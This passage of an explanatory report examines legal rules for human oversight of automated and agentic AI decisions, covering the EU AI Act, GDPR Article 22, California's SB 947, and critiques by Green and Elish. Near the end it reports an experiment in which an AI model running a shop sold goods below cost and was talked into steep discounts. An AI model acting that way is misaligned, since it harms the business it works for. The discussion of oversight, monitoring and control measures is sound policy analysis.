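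Articles 13, 14 and 15 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. A system already in use when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits office installs its system before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

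The amendment also softened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right covers most listed high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge the decision.

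It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which predates the amendment, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The amendment sets new dates for high-risk systems without mentioning Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

### When a decision counts as automated

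The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts some automated decisions. Article 22, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

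The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organisation could pay a clerk to approve every output. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, applicants might have nobody to ask, because SCHUFA would not count as making a decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

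The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it does not settle every case of superficial review. But it does mean that how supervisors behave matters. In the earlier example, caseworkers cleared more than half of the people whom the fraud system had flagged. Their office could use this record to argue that it does not draw strongly on the flags, which would be much harder if they had cleared one person in a hundred.

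A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

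A company can provide that kind of explanation even for an opaque model by changing the input and rerunning the model, but only if it has kept the version that produced the original result.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made that decision. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment, which did not change Article 22.

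### California's law on dismissals

California's "No Robo Bosses Act" limits the use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on such a system. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, for instance by checking personnel files, looking at the employee's work or interviewing witnesses. The employer may not use the system's output for the decision if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

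This is stricter than requiring someone's approval, because the employer cannot use the system's output unless the reviewer finds support for it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, and describe the employee's data on request. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the output. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

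The law has two weaknesses. The reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse scanner wrongly recorded a worker as idle, a reviewer who checks only the scanner's records will confirm the mistake. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law also does not define "primarily relies", so employers may argue that a score was only one factor among several.

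A broader bill that failed in 2025 would have covered almost all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Governor Newsom vetoed it partly because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools, Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*.

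### Green's criticism

Rules like these assume that people can supervise AI systems well. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some emphasised officials' discretion to overrule the system, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

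Green objected that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that should have rejected a poor system can instead adopt it and add a reviewer, which gives the public a false sense of security. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can both blame the reviewer.

Newer rules have not fully answered the first objection. Mitchell and colleagues note that governance frameworks list what supervisors must be able to do but include little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision. Still, supervision can work under good conditions, as it did for the Swedish radiologists who dismissed most of their system's warnings and found more cancers. The objection is strongest against rules that require a supervisor but not those conditions.

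In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the supervisor who takes the blame to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the company behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had done too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had failed at her job, but Uber had designed it around monitoring an automated system, which people are known to do badly.

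Green proposes that before an agency adopts a system, it should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of supervision. The public would then review these arguments, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

The benefits office could get part of this evidence by planting known errors during a trial. In the earlier cost comparison, screening was worthwhile only if caseworkers reversed about 95% of wrong flags. To show this with 95% confidence, the office would have to plant at least 59 errors, and caseworkers would have to catch them all. If they missed any, the office would need a larger test. It would also have to repeat the test later, because caseworkers may become less attentive once the trial is over.

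Green's approach has drawbacks. A small agency may lack the staff to run such trials, and a delay is harmful if the new system is better than current practice. Public approval doesn't guarantee fairness, since voters may support a system that mostly harms an unpopular group. But the approach puts the burden of proof on the agency, which chose the system and can test it, instead of on the people the system affects.

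### Is a responsible person useful anyway?

A supervisor may be worth having even if she catches few errors. In "Humans in the Loop" (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles that people play in automated decisions, such as justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of those affected and taking responsibility. A claimant who has lost her income may reasonably want to speak to someone who can listen and correct the decision.

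This is a good defence of appeals. An appeals officer sees only contested cases, so she has more time for each, and claimants bring her evidence that the system never had. But appeals help only the people who make them. Suppose half of the 198 honest people still accused after the caseworkers' review appeal, and 90% of those appeals succeed. Then 89 people get their payments back and 109 do not.

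Accountability is a weaker reason for making a caseworker sign every output. If she has two minutes per file and no say over the system, holding her responsible creates the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. The manager who chose the system, its threshold and the caseworkers' workload has much more control over the number of errors. A rule that aims at accountability should therefore name that manager as well.

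### Requirements for error

A general duty to supervise does not specify which problem the supervisor should solve. If the concern is error, the most direct requirement is an error budget, a limit set in advance on how many errors of a given kind are acceptable. Under the earlier cost assumptions, the benefits office could set a budget of 26 wrong accusations per 10,000 claims and suspend the system if it exceeded that number. Software companies such as Google use error budgets for outages. A team whose service has used up its budget stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again. This is evidence that the method is practical, but not that it improves decisions about people. Error budgets are also politically difficult, because officials must state publicly how many wrong accusations they are prepared to accept.

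To tell whether it is within its error budget, an office must audit a random sample of cases, including unflagged ones. The statistical basis for sampling is strong. The audit mainly requires staff time, and 300 careful checks at 30 minutes each take 150 hours.

Referral thresholds let the office concentrate its checks where errors are most likely, and simulations on past breast scans support their use. They add little work if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but they miss high-confidence errors on unfamiliar cases, so they can't replace random audits.

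### Requirements for opacity

An office that uses an opaque system needs to record the input in each case, the version of the system, its output and what the caseworker did with that output. Running the system again later is a poor substitute because the result may differ. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but an appeal can take longer. Keeping the records longer helps claimants but also increases the damage if someone steals the data.

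People also need reasons they can contest, even if explanations don't help caseworkers spot errors. Writing these reasons takes caseworkers' time, and publishing exactly what triggers a flag would help fraudsters avoid detection. The office can reduce that risk by disclosing the evidence behind its decision but not every trigger.

A rule could also require a readable model wherever one performs as well as an opaque one. The Fragile Families Challenge and the pneumonia project support this for data in tables, but not for photographs or free text. The drawback is that developers would have to build and compare both kinds of model.

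### Requirements for unpredictability

When nobody can predict an agent's behavior, rules can limit what it is able to do. Narrow permissions are the most dependable measure because separate software can enforce them however the agent behaves. But an agent with few permissions will have to ask for help more often, which can lead to approval fatigue.

Backups and waiting periods can make actions reversible, which limits the harm from steps an agent is permitted to take, such as deleting a database. They require storage and time, and some actions can't be made reversible. If an agent emails a claimant's medical records to a stranger, the office can't undo the disclosure.

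Staged release exposes fewer people to a new version's faults. Suppose a new version of an agent enters the wrong bank details in one update out of 500. If an office first uses it for 1,500 updates and checks them all, the office has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and about three payments will be at risk. If the office uses it for 100,000 updates straight away, about 200 payments will be at risk. Staged release is slower, which matters most when the new version fixes a serious fault in the old one. Small stages will also probably miss very rare failures.

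The power to stop a system helps only if someone notices the problem in time, as Wiener warned. A sudden stop can also do harm, for example by leaving a batch of records half updated, which is why Article 14 requires a "safe state". After a stop, the office must be able to work without the system, so it has to pay for staff who still know how to process claims, even if they rarely have to.

### Why requirements should rise with autonomy

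Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. One reason is that an agent working alone has no supervisor to correct its errors. If a share e of an agent's actions is wrong, and a supervisor corrects a share d of those errors without introducing any of her own, a share e × (1 − d) of the actions remains wrong. For the agent to do as well alone, its own error rate would have to fall to e × (1 − d).

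Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office checks an agent's proposals and corrects 60% of the errors, and the office accepts a 1% error rate in those proposals. The table shows what the office should demand to keep the expected harm the same if it gives the agent more freedom. The last row assumes that an irreversible error does ten times as much harm as a reversible one. The number of trials comes from the rule of three.

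| What the agent may do | Highest acceptable error rate | Trials without an error needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a reversible change for a caseworker to check | 1% | about 300 |
| Make a reversible change alone | 0.4% | about 750 |
| Make an irreversible change alone | 0.04% | about 7,500 |

The more errors a supervisor corrects, the more reliable an agent must be to do as well alone. If a supervisor corrects 90% of the errors made by an agent with a 1% error rate, an agent acting alone would need an error rate of 0.1% to match that result. An agent that performs well under a good supervisor may therefore be far from ready to work without one.

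Article 14 of the AI Act already requires supervision to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it gives no scale like this one. The technical standards still in preparation could supply one.

### Gaps in the law on agents

Legislators wrote most of these rules for systems that produce scores and classifications. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the AI Act fits agents poorly.

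The strictest rules may not apply to an agent, because a system's risk category depends on its intended use, not its autonomy. An agent sold for general office work, for example, might later decide who gets a benefit. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer would not be enough if such uses were foreseeable.

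Article 15's accuracy requirement also depends on somebody being able to tell a right output from a wrong one. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict and no single allocation is correct. They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and employees persuaded it to give steep discounts. The shop lost money over a month, and scoring each answer separately might not have revealed why.

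Robustness is a better fit because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act treats it mainly as resistance to technical faults, with backups and fail-safe plans as the remedies. A backup does not help if an agent has no technical faults but pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. Article 9, which requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. It may not cover harm from an agent's dealings with customers or other agents.

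Another gap is in how the rules divide duties. Suppose one company trains a model, another builds an agent from it, and the benefits office connects the agent to its payment system. The office largely determines how much harm the agent can do, because it decides which tools and permissions the agent gets. Yet Gardhouse and colleagues find that the only duties relevant to performance for a deployer such as the office are to monitor the system and keep logs. The model's developer has heavier duties if the model is among the most capable, but it can't foresee every way others will use the model. The developer also has to tell companies that build on the model about the model's limits, although the Act leaves open how detailed this information must be.

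This is an analysis of the Act's wording, and courts have not yet had to apply the high-risk rules to agents. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that "robustness" could be read more broadly to include failures that arise when several agents interact. The 2026 amendment does mention "Agentic AI", in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The codes help determine which bodies may assess an agent but don't set the standard the agent must meet.

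The other two laws raise similar questions. California's law covers systems that issue "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, a description that may not fit an agent that changes hundreds of work schedules by itself. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions with significant effects, but an agent may produce such effects through many small steps, none of which looks like a decision. If a caseworker approves only the last step, a court would have to decide whether that counts as supervising the whole process.
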